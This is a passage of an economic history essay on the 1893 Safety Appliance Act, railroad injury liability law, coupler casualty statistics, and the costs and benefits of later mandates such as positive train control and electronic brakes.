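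Shaw's point about wages has some merit, and Aldrich allows that risky jobs may have had to pay more. If so, a railroad could have saved on wages by making the work safer. But the companies interchanged cars, so a brakeman handled much the same mixture on every line, and one company could not easily offer him a safer job by improving its own cars.

Iowa's legislature overturned the strict form of the fellow-servant rule in 1862, which gave the state's trainmen one of the best legal positions in the country. But they still had to prove that the railroad had failed to take ordinary care, and they faced the other two defenses.

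### Edward Laughlin's case

Two cars crushed Edward Laughlin at Ackley in September 1868. The Illinois Central kept paying him for six months, which was unusually generous. He had earned $50 a month, and his medicine alone cost $400. He started a lawsuit, according to the case summary in OpenJurist's *36 Iowa*, and his mother, Anne Muldowney, continued it after he died in May 1869. A jury awarded $10,000, nearly seventeen years of his pay.

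The railroad argued that Laughlin had caused his own injury. It hired three doctors to testify that the wound had never threatened his life and that he had caused his own death by trying to recover too quickly. His fellow trainmen refused to testify for his mother, and some helped the company. The engineer, who had eighteen years' experience, testified that he had never seen anyone try to couple cars moving so fast. Employers could put heavy pressure on such witnesses, but Williams-Searle thinks many trainmen also wanted to believe that a competent man would have escaped injury.

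The Iowa Supreme Court reversed the award in 1873. The family won at a second trial, and the railroad appealed again. In *Muldowney v. Illinois Cent. R.* (1874), Justice Cole reversed that judgment too, mainly because the trial judge had refused to give the jury the railroad's instructions on contributory negligence and assumption of risk.

Cole's opinion includes facts that hurt Laughlin's case. At least two people had warned Laughlin that the cars were coming too fast. He had ridden down on them and could have slowed them with the hand brake before he jumped off. The baggage car's bumper was higher than the other and overlapped it by only about two and a half inches, so the two missed. But builders always made baggage cars higher, for the passengers' comfort, and Laughlin had worked with that car for a year or more. Cole could not see how a mismatch that every trainman knew about could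 count as the company's negligence.

On this reasoning, the more common a danger was, the weaker a brakeman's claim became. A railroad could leave an old, familiar hazard in place at little legal risk, though it might lose a lawsuit over a new, hidden one. Cole admired Laughlin and called him faithful and skillful, but wrote that "boldness is the opposite, almost, of care". Yard crews prized that boldness. The family faced another trial six years after the accident.

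Workers sometimes won. In *Romick v. The Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific Railway Company* (1883), the Iowa Supreme Court revived a suit over a fatal coupling accident after the trial judge had ordered the jury to find for the railroad. In *Henry v. Sioux City & P.R. Co.* (1888), the court upheld an injured brakeman's jury verdict only after the case had come before it three times. But in *Coffman v. Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific Railway Co.* (1894), it overturned a verdict for a brakeman's estate more than four years after the accident.

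### Settling for less

Few families could afford to wait that long. By the mid-1880s many railroads had set up departments of lawyers and claims agents to settle cases out of court. The Illinois Central's agents told widows that an appeal could take years and that their lawyers might end up with more than half of any award. Williams-Searle found the results in the company's records for the early 1890s. Three of the settlements concerned dead brakemen:

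| Brakeman | Amount the family sued for | Settlement | Share of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albinus Roy | $12,000 | $500 | 4.2% |
| A. J. Stewart | $15,000 | $800 | 5.3% |
| Edward Lumley | $4,980 | $305 | 6.1% |

The company settled nine injury and death cases between 1890 and 1893, and half the claimants received less than 6 percent of what they had asked for. The percentages make the settlements look a little worse than they were, since lawyers had every reason to start high. The three families received about $535 on average, roughly a year of a brakeman's pay. Some men who held out did better. F. H. Knott, a fireman who had fallen into a coal tender, fought the company for three years and got about 40 percent of the $25,000 he wanted.

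Many others never sued, or gave up the right without knowing it. E. B. Jessup, who lost a foot on the Chicago and North Western and could not read, signed a release that he took for a receipt. Aldrich cites surveys of all industries from about 1900 in which only half the families of workers killed on the job recovered anything, and the average payment was about half a year's wages. He puts the cost of a railroad worker's death before 1908 at perhaps $200.

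### The cost of a death and the cost of a coupler

By Aldrich's figures, 1.73 of every thousand trainmen died coupling cars in 1889. At that rate, about 310 of the 179,636 trainmen working in 1893 would have died this way. At $200 per death, this would have cost the railroads about $62,000 a year.

If the new equipment cost $25 million, the low end of the railroad lobbyists' estimate, and the companies borrowed at 5 percent, the interest alone would have come to $1.25 million a year, twenty times what the deaths cost them. Even at $2,000 a death, the price Aldrich gives for the years after 1908, the deaths would have cost $620,000, about half the interest. Preventing every death would have saved enough to cover the interest only if each death cost the companies about $4,000 or more.

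This leaves out nonfatal injuries, deaths in braking, damaged freight, and any gain in productivity. Injuries were by far the most numerous. President Harrison's 1892 message to Congress, which the U.S. Supreme Court later quoted, reported that 26,140 employees were injured in the year to June 1891, more than 36 percent of them in coupling and uncoupling. That is at least 9,400 coupling injuries. If each death cost the railroads $200, each of those injuries would have had to cost them about $126 to make up the rest of the interest. That was two and a half to three months' pay for a brakeman, and the average man with a crushed finger is unlikely to have collected so much. If each death cost $2,000, an average of $67 an injury would have been enough, so couplers might have paid for themselves at 1908 prices.

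At the old prices per death, preventing braking deaths as well as coupling deaths would still not have justified the cost of the equipment. Braking deaths were nearly twice as common as coupling deaths, at 3.25 per thousand trainmen, or about 584 a year. But the lobbyists' $25 million may not have included the brakes. Fishlow estimated that brakes and couplers together cost more than $80 million, on which the yearly interest would exceed $4 million. A year's coupling and braking deaths would come to about $180,000 at $200 each, or $1.8 million at $2,000. The savings in freight and working time may have been larger than any of these sums, but most of those savings depended on nearly every car having the equipment.

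Juries put a much higher value on a brakeman's life. If all 310 families had collected the $10,000 that the first jury awarded for Laughlin's death, coupling deaths would have cost the railroads $3.1 million a year, two and a half times the interest on the lower estimate. The defenses, the appeals and the claims agents reduced the cost per death to $200.

### What the Act did for injured workers

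The 1893 Act made it easier for injured workers to win coupling cases in two ways. Section 8 removed the assumption-of-risk defense when unlawful equipment caused the injury. The Act also simplified what the jury had to decide. Before, a brakeman had to show that the company had been careless, and the company could reply that other railroads used the same couplers. Under the Act, he could instead show that the couplers did not lock on impact.

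How much this mattered depended on how judges interpreted the Act. The first important interpretation came in 1902, when an appeals court ruled against Johnson, the brakeman who had lost a hand between a locomotive with a Janney coupler and a dining car with an incompatible Miller hook. The accident happened at Promontory, Utah, on August 5, 1900, four days after the extended deadline. The court read the Act narrowly because the Act imposed a penalty and changed the common law, the rules judges had built up through their decisions.

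Chief Justice Melville Fuller rejected this in *Johnson v. Southern Pacific* (1904), after the U.S. Supreme Court had let the federal government take part in the argument. He wrote that Congress's main aim was to protect employees, and that courts could not read the law so narrowly that they defeated its plain purpose. A railroad could choose any coupler design, but the couplers it brought together had to work with each other. According to a newspaper report, *Cars Must Have Safety Couplers*, officials at the ICC and the Department of Justice considered the decision a "decided step forward" for railroad employees.

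But Johnson won only a new trial. Fuller left open whether the railroad could still defeat him by proving contributory negligence, which section 8 did not mention. This was a serious gap, because a lawyer could describe the same act as either assumption of risk or contributory negligence. A brakeman who stepped between two cars he knew to be dangerous had assumed the risk, but he had arguably also been careless. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes warned in a 1907 coupling case that courts might take away the worker's new right by giving the old defense another name.

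*St. Louis, Iron Mountain and Southern Railway Company v. Taylor*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1908, concerned a brakeman who had died between two cars while coupling them. His side's only claim was that the drawbars did not meet the height standard set under the Act. The Court held that Congress could constitutionally let the railroads' own association propose the height and the ICC announce it. It also held that the duty to comply was absolute, so a railroad that used a car with a drawbar at the wrong height had broken the law, however carefully it had inspected and maintained the car.

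In *Southern Railway v. United States* (1911), the government sued for penalties over defective couplers, some of them on cars carrying goods within a single state. According to Justice Pitney's later summary, the Court held that since 1903 the law had covered every car and locomotive on a railroad that was a highway of interstate commerce, regardless of how the vehicle was being used at the time.

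### The liability laws of 1906 and 1908

The Safety Appliance Act did nothing for a trainman hurt by another employee's mistake or by a hazard that no safety law covered. When the Iowa Bureau of Labor Statistics asked workers in 1905 what legislation they wanted, a brakeman from Council Bluffs called for better enforcement of the safety law and for a liability law "that will force railways to take care of the cripples they make."

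Congress passed a liability law for railroads in 1906, but the Supreme Court struck it down in January 1908 because it also covered employees who had no part in interstate commerce. Congress answered on April 22 with a narrower law, the Federal Employers' Liability Act. Its opening clause, which Benson (1914), in *Thornbro v. Kansas City, Mexico & Orient Railway Co.*, quotes in a suit over a brakeman's death, covered people working for a railroad "while engaging in commerce" between the states. It changed each of the old defenses:

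- the railroad had to answer for the negligence of any of its employees, which ended the fellow-servant rule for these workers;
- a worker's own negligence reduced his damages in proportion instead of wiping them out, and did not reduce them at all if the railroad's violation of a safety law had contributed to the injury;
- assumption of risk survived, except where such a violation had contributed.

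The law also voided contracts that railroads used to try to escape liability, including the releases their relief funds had required. States copied parts of the law. The Iowa Code's *Contributory and comparative negligence* (2016) requires juries to reduce a railroad worker's damages in proportion to his negligence, a provision that dates back to at least 1913.

A Tennessee case shows how much a worker still gained from a safety law after 1908. In October 1910 a switchman named Crockett was riding a freight car behind a switch engine when the car broke loose, rolled into some standing cars, and threw him against the brake. The track was wet and uneven, with broken ties. The engine's drawbar was only 30 inches high, an inch and a half below the minimum, so the couplers barely gripped. Crockett had worked on that track with that engine before and knew cars came loose there.

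The railroad argued that Crockett had therefore assumed the risk. Pitney agreed in 1914 that the defense still existed. If the bad track had been the only cause, the defense would probably have defeated Crockett's claim, because no safety law covered broken ties. But the drawbar's height was off by an inch and a half, which violated the Safety Appliance Act. Pitney found that the Act's height rule had applied to locomotives as well as freight cars since 1903. The violation made Crockett's knowledge of the risk irrelevant, and he kept his verdict.

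The U.S. Supreme Court took the same approach in a 1916 New Jersey case. An engine had backed up to a car and failed to couple. The plaintiff saw that one coupler was out of line and put his arm in to straighten it, and the equipment caught him. The railroad complained that nobody had proved it negligent. The Court replied that if the coupler did not meet the statute, "nothing else needs to be considered". Laughlin had also reached into a danger he could see, and under the old rules that had been enough to overturn two verdicts.

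*Texas and Pacific v. Rigsby*, decided earlier that year, extended the principle. Rigsby, a switchman in Texas, fell from a boxcar because of a defective handhold while his crew was taking damaged cars to the repair shop. The 1908 law did not protect him because he was not working in interstate commerce. The Court still allowed him to recover damages, holding that Congress had passed the safety laws to benefit men like him and that the violation itself gave him a right to damages.

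### Safety First

Aldrich considers the higher cost of accidents far more important than most of the safety rules Congress passed after 1900. The 1908 law raised the cost of a railroad worker's death from perhaps $200 to $2,000. States began passing workers' compensation laws for other industries in 1910, and forty-four had them by 1921. Under these laws, the employer paid a fixed amount for each injury, and the worker no longer had to prove that anyone was at fault.

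Large companies then began to treat safety as a business problem, under the slogan "Safety First". They put guards on machines, hired engineers to run safety departments, and formed committees of workers and managers to look for hazards. Ralph Richards, a claims agent, started such committees in 1910 on the Chicago and North Western, the railroad that had turned Jessup away. He had spent years settling injury cases, so he knew what they cost. In 1913 companies founded the National Safety Council to share what they had learned.

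Aldrich dates the long decline in American work injuries from this period. Deaths among railroad employees fell steadily after 1910. In steel, injuries dropped from 44.1 per million hours worked in 1910–13 to 11.7 in 1937–39, and deaths fell by about two-thirds. He attributes the decline only partly to liability. Workers also changed jobs less often, so fewer were new and inexperienced, and electric power eliminated many dangerous belts and shafts.

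The uneven results support his explanation that cost drove the change. Small firms improved less, and they paid about the same insurance premium whatever their accident record, so a safer shop saved them little. Large firms also had more money to spend on engineers and more to fear from bad publicity, which may explain part of the difference. Underground coal mines improved only modestly. Many were small, and making them safer was expensive.

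A good general argument for liability in cases like these is that employers who have to pay for each injury have a reason to find the hazards themselves and to start with those that are cheapest to fix. A legislature cannot list every exposed gear, loose ladder and badly placed lever in the country, and its list would soon be out of date. A fixed payment without a trial strengthens the employer's incentive, because the company can then save money only by preventing accidents, not by winning in court.

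### Why liability had not brought couplers

Before 1908, a death cost a railroad about a tenth of the $2,000 it cost afterward. Nearly every car already had the new equipment by 1908, so the higher cost was never tested as a way to persuade the companies to buy couplers.

Besides the price, the difficulty was that a railroad got only part of the benefit of the couplers it installed. A guard on a factory saw protects the owner's workers as soon as it is installed, and the owner keeps everything it saves in damages. A new coupler on a freight car protected whichever crew handled the car, and only when the next car had one too. If half the cars on a railroad's line belonged to companies that had equipped none, the railroad could equip all its own cars and still avoid only about a quarter of its coupling injuries, because only about a quarter of couplings would join two equipped cars. When its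 cars ran on other lines, any savings in damages went to those railroads.

Higher damages would have made this bargain less bad, but each railroad would still have had a reason to wait for the others. The damages might have had more effect by pushing the companies to act together. With $3.1 million a year at stake, the railroads would have had a strong motive to agree on a date for changing couplers, as they had agreed on time zones. They would still have needed a way to deal with any member that broke the agreement.

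Couplers also needed less of the search for hazards and remedies that liability encourages, because by 1888 the industry knew the hazard, had a remedy, and had agreed on a standard shape. The industry had no way to make hundreds of companies buy couplers of that shape at about the same time, but a law with a deadline could. Congress later wrote detailed rules for lesser hazards on locomotives and cars, and Aldrich finds that most of these did some good but that together they made little difference.

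## What the casualty figures show, 1889–1908

In the year to June 1893, 310 American trainmen died coupling or uncoupling cars and 8,753 were injured. In the year to June 1908, 198 died and 3,116 were injured, although the railroads employed 57 percent more trainmen. McDonald, who takes these counts from the *Railway Age Gazette*, credits the Safety Appliance Acts with a rapid and dramatic effect. The Acts probably did have a large effect, but a depression, a recovery and changes in reporting also affected the counts. The yearly figures help separate these influences.

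The casualty rates below are McDonald's counts divided by the number of trainmen. The coupler percentages are calculated from equipment counts in *Automatic Couplings and the Safety of Railway Workers*, a 1920s study by the International Labour Office. Neither source prints the rates or percentages in this form.

| Year to June 30 | Cars and locomotives with automatic couplers | Coupling deaths per 1,000 trainmen | Coupling injuries per 1,000 trainmen |
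|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 25% | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 27% | 1.13 | 34.6 |
| 1895 | 31% | 1.20 | 38.5 |
| 1896 | 41% | 0.96 | 39.6 |
| 1897 | 51% | 0.91 | 29.1 |
| 1898 | 67% | 1.07 | 31.0 |
| 1899 | 81% | 1.01 | 28.3 |
| 1900 | 94% | 0.98 | 19.9 |
| 1901 | 97% | 0.78 | 11.4 |
| 1902 | 98% | 0.63 | 10.9 |
| 1903 | 99% | 0.83 | 11.9 |
| 1904 | 99% | 1.06 | 13.8 |
| 1905 | 99% | 0.82 | 12.5 |
| 1906 | 99% | 0.93 | 12.6 |
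| 1907 | no figure | 0.86 | 12.8 |
| 1908 | no figure | 0.70 | 11.1 |

In 1893 there were 2.41 coupling deaths for every thousand trainmen. The International Labour Office mistakenly reported this as 2.41 deaths per thousand couplings. At that rate, a brakeman who coupled thirty cars a day would have survived about two weeks on average.

### The depression and the deadline

The largest fall in the death rate, from 1.73 to 1.13, came between 1893 and 1894, more than three years before the original deadline. The railroads added automatic couplers to only about 35,000 of their 1.3 million vehicles that year, so the couplers cannot explain much of the fall. The depression is a better explanation, because traffic fell and the companies cut about one in nine trainmen, presumably starting with the newest. Aldrich finds that safety in American industry generally got worse in booms, when employers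 ran their plant at its limit and hired inexperienced men, so a slump should have the opposite effect.

Between 1893 and 1907, the death rate fell by half and the injury rate by about three-quarters. Both years came at the end of a boom, so comparing them is fairer than comparing the averages for 1894–1900 and 1901–1908. The average death rate fell by only about a fifth between those periods, from 1.03 to 0.83 per thousand, but the earlier years were mostly depressed and the later ones mostly busy, which biases the comparison against the couplers.

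The injury figures are better evidence that the law worked, because the rate fell around the extended deadline. It dropped from 19.9 per thousand in the year to June 1900 to 11.4 in the next year, which began a month before the deadline. This time there was no depression to lower the rate, and the number of trainmen was growing. A general change in reporting also seems unlikely, because the rate for injuries of all kinds among all railroad employees, which the International Labour Office also lists, hardly changed, from 39.0 to 38.4 per thousand.

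Fitting automatic couplers to the last cars apparently reduced injuries the most. Between June 1894 and June 1899 the share of equipment with automatic couplers tripled, from 27 to 81 percent, but the injury rate fell by only 18 percent. Over the next two years the share rose by 17 percentage points and the injury rate fell by 60 percent. Part of the reason is that a coupling was automatic only if both cars had the new coupler. If cars had been in random order, 65 percent of couplings would have been automatic in June 1899 and 95 percent in June 1901.

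That cannot be the whole explanation, since by the same arithmetic only 7 percent of couplings were automatic in 1894. Returning traffic probably raised the risk in the late 1890s. Mismatched couplings may also have been especially dangerous, as the car builders' committee had warned in 1886. They would have made up half of all couplings in 1897, almost a third in 1899 and 5 percent in 1901. The injury figures fit the committee's warning but are too rough to prove it.

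### Why deaths fell less than injuries

Automatic couplers made crushed hands much rarer, but men still had reasons to go between cars. The ICC counted accidents while connecting air hoses, steam hoses and safety chains as coupling accidents. Europeans who opposed automatic couplers pointed out that men would still have to connect the brake and heating pipes by hand. Air brakes meant that men no longer had to work on the roofs, but they now had to connect air hoses between the cars, where the train could easily kill them if it moved.

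Men also had to go between cars when couplers were broken. In 1904, federal inspectors found defective safety equipment on nearly a third of the cars they examined, and the coupling death rate rose to 1.06, higher than in 1900. By 1908 it had fallen to 0.70. Better maintenance may have contributed, but traffic was also down that year, and the rates vary a good deal from year to year.

In the *Railway Age Gazette*'s view, better reporting had hidden part of the improvement. In 1901 Congress required monthly accident reports, which did not always agree with the companies' annual returns. Chest of Books' *Railway Accidents*, an extract from an old reference work, uses the annual returns and gives 281 employees of all kinds killed in coupling in the year to June 1903. The International Labour Office gives 253 for the same year. A difference of a tenth makes small year-to-year changes meaningless,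 but it could not produce a fall of three-quarters in injuries.

Counting a different group of workers barely changes that result. The ICC's own calculation, reported in a newspaper item headed *Safety Appliances in Coupling Cars*, covered only men employed in coupling. One in 13 of them suffered a coupling injury in 1893 and one in 62 in 1908, a fall of 79 percent. Among all trainmen, including engineers and firemen, the fall was 77 percent.

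### Britain as a comparison

British railways did not adopt automatic couplers, so they give some idea of what might have happened to American trainmen without such couplers. The rates in this table are Aldrich's, except those for "other causes", which are the total minus coupling and braking deaths. Braking deaths here are deaths from falling from cars or hitting overhead obstructions.

| Deaths per 1,000 workers | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
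|---|---|---|---|
| American trainmen, coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| American trainmen, braking | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| American trainmen, other causes | 3.54 | 2.81 | 4.54 |
| American trainmen, all causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |
| British trainmen, coupling | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| British trainmen, all causes | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |

From 1889 to 1901 the coupling death rate fell by 0.95 per thousand in America and by 0.20 in Britain, a difference of 0.75. If the American rate had fallen only as much as Britain's, about 157 more of America's 209,043 trainmen would have died in coupling accidents in 1901.

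Other reasonable methods give smaller estimates. The American rate started almost twice as high as Britain's, so it had further to fall. If it had fallen by 21 percent, as Britain's did, it would have been 1.36 per thousand in 1901 instead of 0.78, a difference of about 122 deaths. Starting from 1895 avoids crediting the couplers with the depression's first effects and gives a difference of only 0.33 per thousand, or about 69 deaths. All of these estimates are calculated from Aldrich's rates, and none separates the Act's effect from that of the couplers the railroads would have bought anyway.

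The American coupling and braking rates that Aldrich gives for 1889, the starting date, probably belong to 1893. Both carry a footnote mark, but the note is not printed, and 1.73 is exactly the rate for 1893. Redating them would change the coupling comparison only a little, because the British rate moved slowly.

The mismatch in job categories is a more serious weakness. Aldrich's British trainmen are guards, brakemen and shunters, who sorted and coupled cars in yards. His American trainmen evidently include engineers and firemen, who did little coupling, so the American rate looks lower than it was for the men who coupled cars. In his figures, the two countries appear almost equal by 1901. When the International Labour Office divided coupling deaths by all railroad employees instead, it got 0.14 per thousand for the United States in 1905–14, still seven times the British rate of 0.02 in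 1911–14.

The risk varied greatly even within the British group. In April 1901, a member told the House of Commons that 23 of the 9,244 shunters had died at work in the first half of 1900 (Hansard, *Accidents to Railway Servants*). That is a yearly rate of about five per thousand, more than twice Aldrich's 1901 rate for British trainmen as a whole.

Britain also had its own remedy, a pole that shunters used to lift the coupling on a goods wagon from beside the track, so they did not have to step between wagons. A British official, Colonel Yorke, credited the low death rate in 1908 mainly to this pole, along with better lighting and discipline and the removal of an older type of shackle. If some of these improvements came during the 1890s, they enlarged the British fall, and the comparison understates the effect of the American couplers. But the countries also differed in traffic and in how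 far trains ran, which could bias the comparison either way.

Railways on the European continent also kept hand couplings, and they typically had 0.11 to 0.12 coupling deaths per thousand employees. The American link and pin was much more dangerous, killing about 0.5 per thousand employees in 1893. The automatic coupler brought the American rate down to roughly the continental level.

### The dangers that remained

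Overall, American trainmen's work did not become much safer. Their death rate from all causes was 8.52 per thousand in 1889, 6.45 in 1895 and 7.35 in 1901. *Railway Accidents* reports that 2,070 trainmen died in the year to June 1903, which works out at 8.16 per thousand. About one trainman in ten was injured that year, compared with one in nine in 1893. Coupling's share of trainmen's injuries fell from 44 percent in 1893 to about 12 percent in 1903, so injuries from other causes must have risen considerably.

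Deaths from other causes rose from 2.81 per thousand in 1895 to 4.54 in 1901, more than offsetting the fall in coupling and braking deaths. The International Labour Office attributes the general rise in accidents to heavier, denser and faster traffic. Aldrich blames many collisions and derailments on poor track and a lack of signals, which the 1893 Act did not address. Better brakes may even have encouraged companies to run trains faster, though we cannot tell from the casualty figures how much difference this made.

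Braking deaths fell by more than a third but were still more than twice as common as coupling deaths in 1901, partly because air brakes spread more slowly than couplers. Hand brakes also remained in use, and men continued to climb on cars.

Trainmen did benefit from the couplers, because without them the risk from coupling would probably have grown with traffic, as other risks did. If coupling deaths had risen after 1895 at the same rate as deaths from other causes, they would have reached 1.94 per thousand in 1901 instead of 0.78. That estimate is probably too high, since faster trains do not make coupling in a yard proportionally more dangerous. But it is based on the same men on the same railroads, unlike a comparison with the British figures.

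### What the Act added to voluntary adoption

Aldrich writes that the railroads began to install the new equipment after 1888 because it promised higher productivity as well as safety, and that the ICC's first accident statistics sped up adoption. According to *Use Of Air Or Train Brakes*, under 8 percent of cars and locomotives had automatic couplers in 1889, and 25 percent had them by June 1893, four months after the Act passed.

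We can estimate what would have happened without the Act by extending that early trend. If the share had kept growing by about four percentage points a year, it would have been 54 percent in 1900 and would not have reached the actual 1900 level of 94 percent until around 1910. But new equipment often spreads along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A logistic curve, which has this shape, drawn through the 1889 and 1893 figures gives 77 percent in 1900 and 94 percent around 1905. On these assumptions, the Act brought nearly universal couplers forward by five to ten years.

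Neither curve accounts for the depression, which would probably have delayed voluntary buying further. Without the threat of legislation before 1893, early adoption might also have been slower. But each new coupler made the others more useful, so once most cars had them, the remaining companies might have hurried to catch up without a law.

The timing of purchases suggests that the deadline mattered. The share of vehicles with automatic couplers rose by less than 3 percentage points in the year to June 1894 and by 4 in the next. It rose by 10 in the year to June 1897, by 16 in the year that included the original deadline, and by 14 in each of the next two years. Business was recovering by then, so companies could better afford the equipment, but growth in the fleet explains only part of the increase. Between 1897 and 1900 the number of vehicles with automatic couplers grew by about 725,000,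 while the total number of vehicles grew by only 155,000, so the railroads must have refitted or replaced at least 570,000 old ones.

Brakes provide another test, because the Act did not require them on every car. In 1889 about 12 percent of equipment had brakes and less than 8 percent had automatic couplers. By June 1903, according to Chest of Books' *Railway Equipment*, 1,770,558 of the country's 1,797,260 locomotives and cars (98.5 percent) had automatic couplers, but only 1,462,259 (81 percent) had train brakes. The same companies bought both devices through the same depression and recovery, and the device with the stricter rule spread faster. A difference in cost may explain some of the gap. Usselman notes that many railroads asking for more time said the depression had kept them from buying freight brakes.

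Extra pay for dangerous work could also have given companies a reason to improve safety without a law, though the interchange of cars weakened that incentive. Kim and Fishback (1993), in *Institutional Change, Compensating Differentials, and Accident Risk in American Railroading, 1892–1945*, found that this extra pay shrank as unions and the federal government became more involved in the industry. The study does not estimate how many casualties the Act prevented.

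European railroads went a long time without changing their couplers. France, Britain, Germany and several other countries experimented with automatic couplers after the American law, but the International Labour Office found few practical results by the 1920s. In 1908, a British committee chairman asked whether so few accidents justified the expense, and how the railways would cope with the disruption and danger of the transition. American companies had stronger reasons to change because the link and pin was far more dangerous than European couplers, and a quarter of their equipment already had a standard automatic coupler. So voluntary adoption would probably have gone further in America than it did in Europe.

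The S-shaped curve allows a rough estimate of how many more trainmen would have been hurt or killed because of the delay. On that curve, 82 percent of American equipment would have had automatic couplers in 1901, about the share that actually had them in 1899. If the casualty rates had also stayed at their 1899 levels, coupling accidents would have injured about 3,500 more trainmen in 1901 and killed about 47 more.

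## Later railroad mandates that did not pay for themselves, 2008–2026

Automatic couplers and air brakes let railroads assemble freight trains faster and run much heavier ones, so the railroads recovered at least part of what Congress made them spend. They recovered far less from positive train control, which stops a train automatically before certain accidents. Congress required it in 2008, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) then estimated that it would cost about twenty times what it saved, and the railroads finished installing it in 2020. An AI safety measure that costs a developer money and brings in nothing may resemble positive train control more than the coupler.

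### How positive train control works

In the version most freight railroads use, a computer on the locomotive holds a map of the track and its speed limits. It follows the train's position by satellite and receives the state of signals and switches by radio. It continually calculates the train's stopping distance from its speed, weight and length and the slope of the track. If the train comes too close to a red signal or a slow curve, the computer warns the engineer. If the engineer does not slow down, it applies the air brakes.

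Congress required the system to prevent four things: collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering track where crews are working, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. Congress left the design to the railroads. The system does nothing about broken rails or failed wheel bearings, and little about collisions at road crossings.

Railroads now run their locomotives over one another's lines, as they have long done with freight cars. Each locomotive therefore has to work with the equipment on every line it uses, so no large railroad could finish the job alone.

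### From Chatsworth to completion

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot issue rules, began recommending automatic train control in 1970, after a head-on collision in Darien, Connecticut. Congress did not require it nationally for almost four decades. On September 12, 2008, a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a Union Pacific freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The NTSB found that the commuter train's engineer had been sending text messages and that positive train control would have stopped the train.

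President George W. Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act about five weeks later. It gave railroads until December 31, 2015, to install the system on main lines that carried passengers or the most toxic chemicals.

In 1893 Congress required equipment that railroads could already buy and that Westinghouse had demonstrated on fifty-car trains. In 2008 no existing system could work across the whole national network. The companies had to agree on common standards, develop software, fit thousands of locomotives and put up thousands of radio antennas. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, warned in 2013 that most railroads would miss the deadline, and suggested letting the FRA grant extensions case by case.

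As the deadline approached, railroads announced that they would stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals on unequipped lines rather than break the law. Congress gave way in October 2015, as the ICC had in 1897. It moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for companies that had installed the hardware and met certain other conditions. Most railroads used the extra time. On December 29, 2020, the FRA announced that the system was working on all 57,536 route miles that required it.

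People died in preventable accidents while railroads were still installing positive train control. In May 2015 an Amtrak train entered a 50-mile-an-hour curve in Philadelphia at 106 and derailed, killing eight. That was before the original deadline, so the extension made no difference. The extension may have mattered in two later accidents. In December 2017 a train took a 30-mile-an-hour curve at DuPont, Washington, at about 78, and three people died. Two months later, at Cayce, South Carolina, a misaligned switch sent an Amtrak train into a parked freight train, killing two of the Amtrak crew. The signals at Cayce were off because workers were upgrading them for positive train control.

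### Costs twenty times the benefits

In its January 2010 rule, the FRA estimated that over twenty years the system would cost $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion and yield safety benefits of $440 million to $674 million, depending on the discount rate. *The Wrong Track* (Stout 2026), a brief for the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), estimates that freight railroads actually spent $10 billion to $15 billion, so the FRA was about right on cost.

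The benefits were small because the accidents are rare. The NTSB counts 154 accidents since 1969 that the system could have prevented. They killed a little over 300 people in about fifty years, or six a year. If the system prevents six deaths a year for twenty years, its cost of $10 billion to $15 billion comes to between $83 million and $125 million per life. The Department of Transportation valued a life at about $6 million when the FRA made its estimate. Preventing injuries and wrecked trains narrows the gap, but the FRA had already counted those benefits.

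By this test, the couplers and brakes required by the 1893 Act were probably worth their cost to the country, even without counting the gains from heavier trains. The FRA could not find enough benefits from positive train control, to railroads or anyone else, to cover its cost. Deaths from coupling and braking fell by 2.17 per thousand trainmen between the start of the 1890s and 1901, or about 450 lives a year for the workforce of 1901. At the $10,000 that a jury first awarded for Edward Laughlin's death, those lives were worth $4.5 million a year. Interest at 5 percent on the equipment's cost, $80 million by Fishlow's estimate, would have been $4 million a year. This comparison is too generous in crediting the equipment with the whole fall in deaths, but it leaves out thousands of crushed hands.

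One defense of the mandate is that past accidents are a poor guide to the worst possible one. In January 2005 a misplaced switch at Graniteville, South Carolina, led to a collision that released chlorine gas and killed nine people. A similar release in a large city could kill far more. But the shortfall in the FRA's lower estimate was about $9 billion, or some 1,500 lives at $6 million each. Positive train control would break even if it were certain to prevent one disaster of that size in twenty years. If the chance of such a disaster were one in a hundred, preventing it would add only about $90 million to the benefits. The case for the mandate therefore depends on how likely such a disaster is, which nobody can measure well.

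The money could also have been spent on making road crossings safer. Roughly 250 people a year die at American road crossings, about forty times as many as in the accidents that positive train control addresses. But Congress was responding to the Chatsworth collision and did not let the railroads choose between the two. The FRA had to issue the rule regardless of what its economists found.

### The electronic brake rule

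Electronically controlled brakes had a much better ratio of benefits to costs, at least at first, but the government withdrew the requirement to use them before it took effect.

These brakes still run on compressed air, but an electric signal applies them on every car at the same moment, which prevents the shocks seen in the trials of the 1880s. Westinghouse had doubted that anyone would maintain electric valves on freight cars. His objection applies less to trains that carry only oil, because the same cars often stay together from the oil field to the refinery and back.

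In May 2015, after several oil trains had derailed and burned, the Department of Transportation required the brakes on trains that had seventy or more loaded tank cars of flammable liquid and ran faster than 30 miles an hour. The first deadline was in 2021. The department expected the brakes to prevent $470 million to $1.1 billion in damage over twenty years and to cost roughly half a billion dollars or somewhat more.

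The railroads disputed those figures, and in December 2015 Congress ordered new tests and a new analysis. The department had to drop the rule if the costs exceeded the benefits. The GAO reported in 2016 that the department's estimates rested on limited data, and a National Academies panel could not say in 2017 whether the brakes performed better in an emergency than the alternatives. In its new analysis, the department lowered its estimate of the benefits to between $131 million and $374 million, partly because railroads were carrying less oil, and it withdrew the rule in September 2018. The Associated Press then found that the department had left out up to $117 million in avoided damage. Officials admitted the mistake but did not change their decision.

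So the department dropped the brake rule, which had come fairly close to breaking even, and enforced the positive train control rule, which its own railroad agency thought would lose more than ninety cents on the dollar. It did so because Congress had required positive train control by a set date but had made the brake rule conditional on a calculation that the companies could contest.

### The Railway Safety Act

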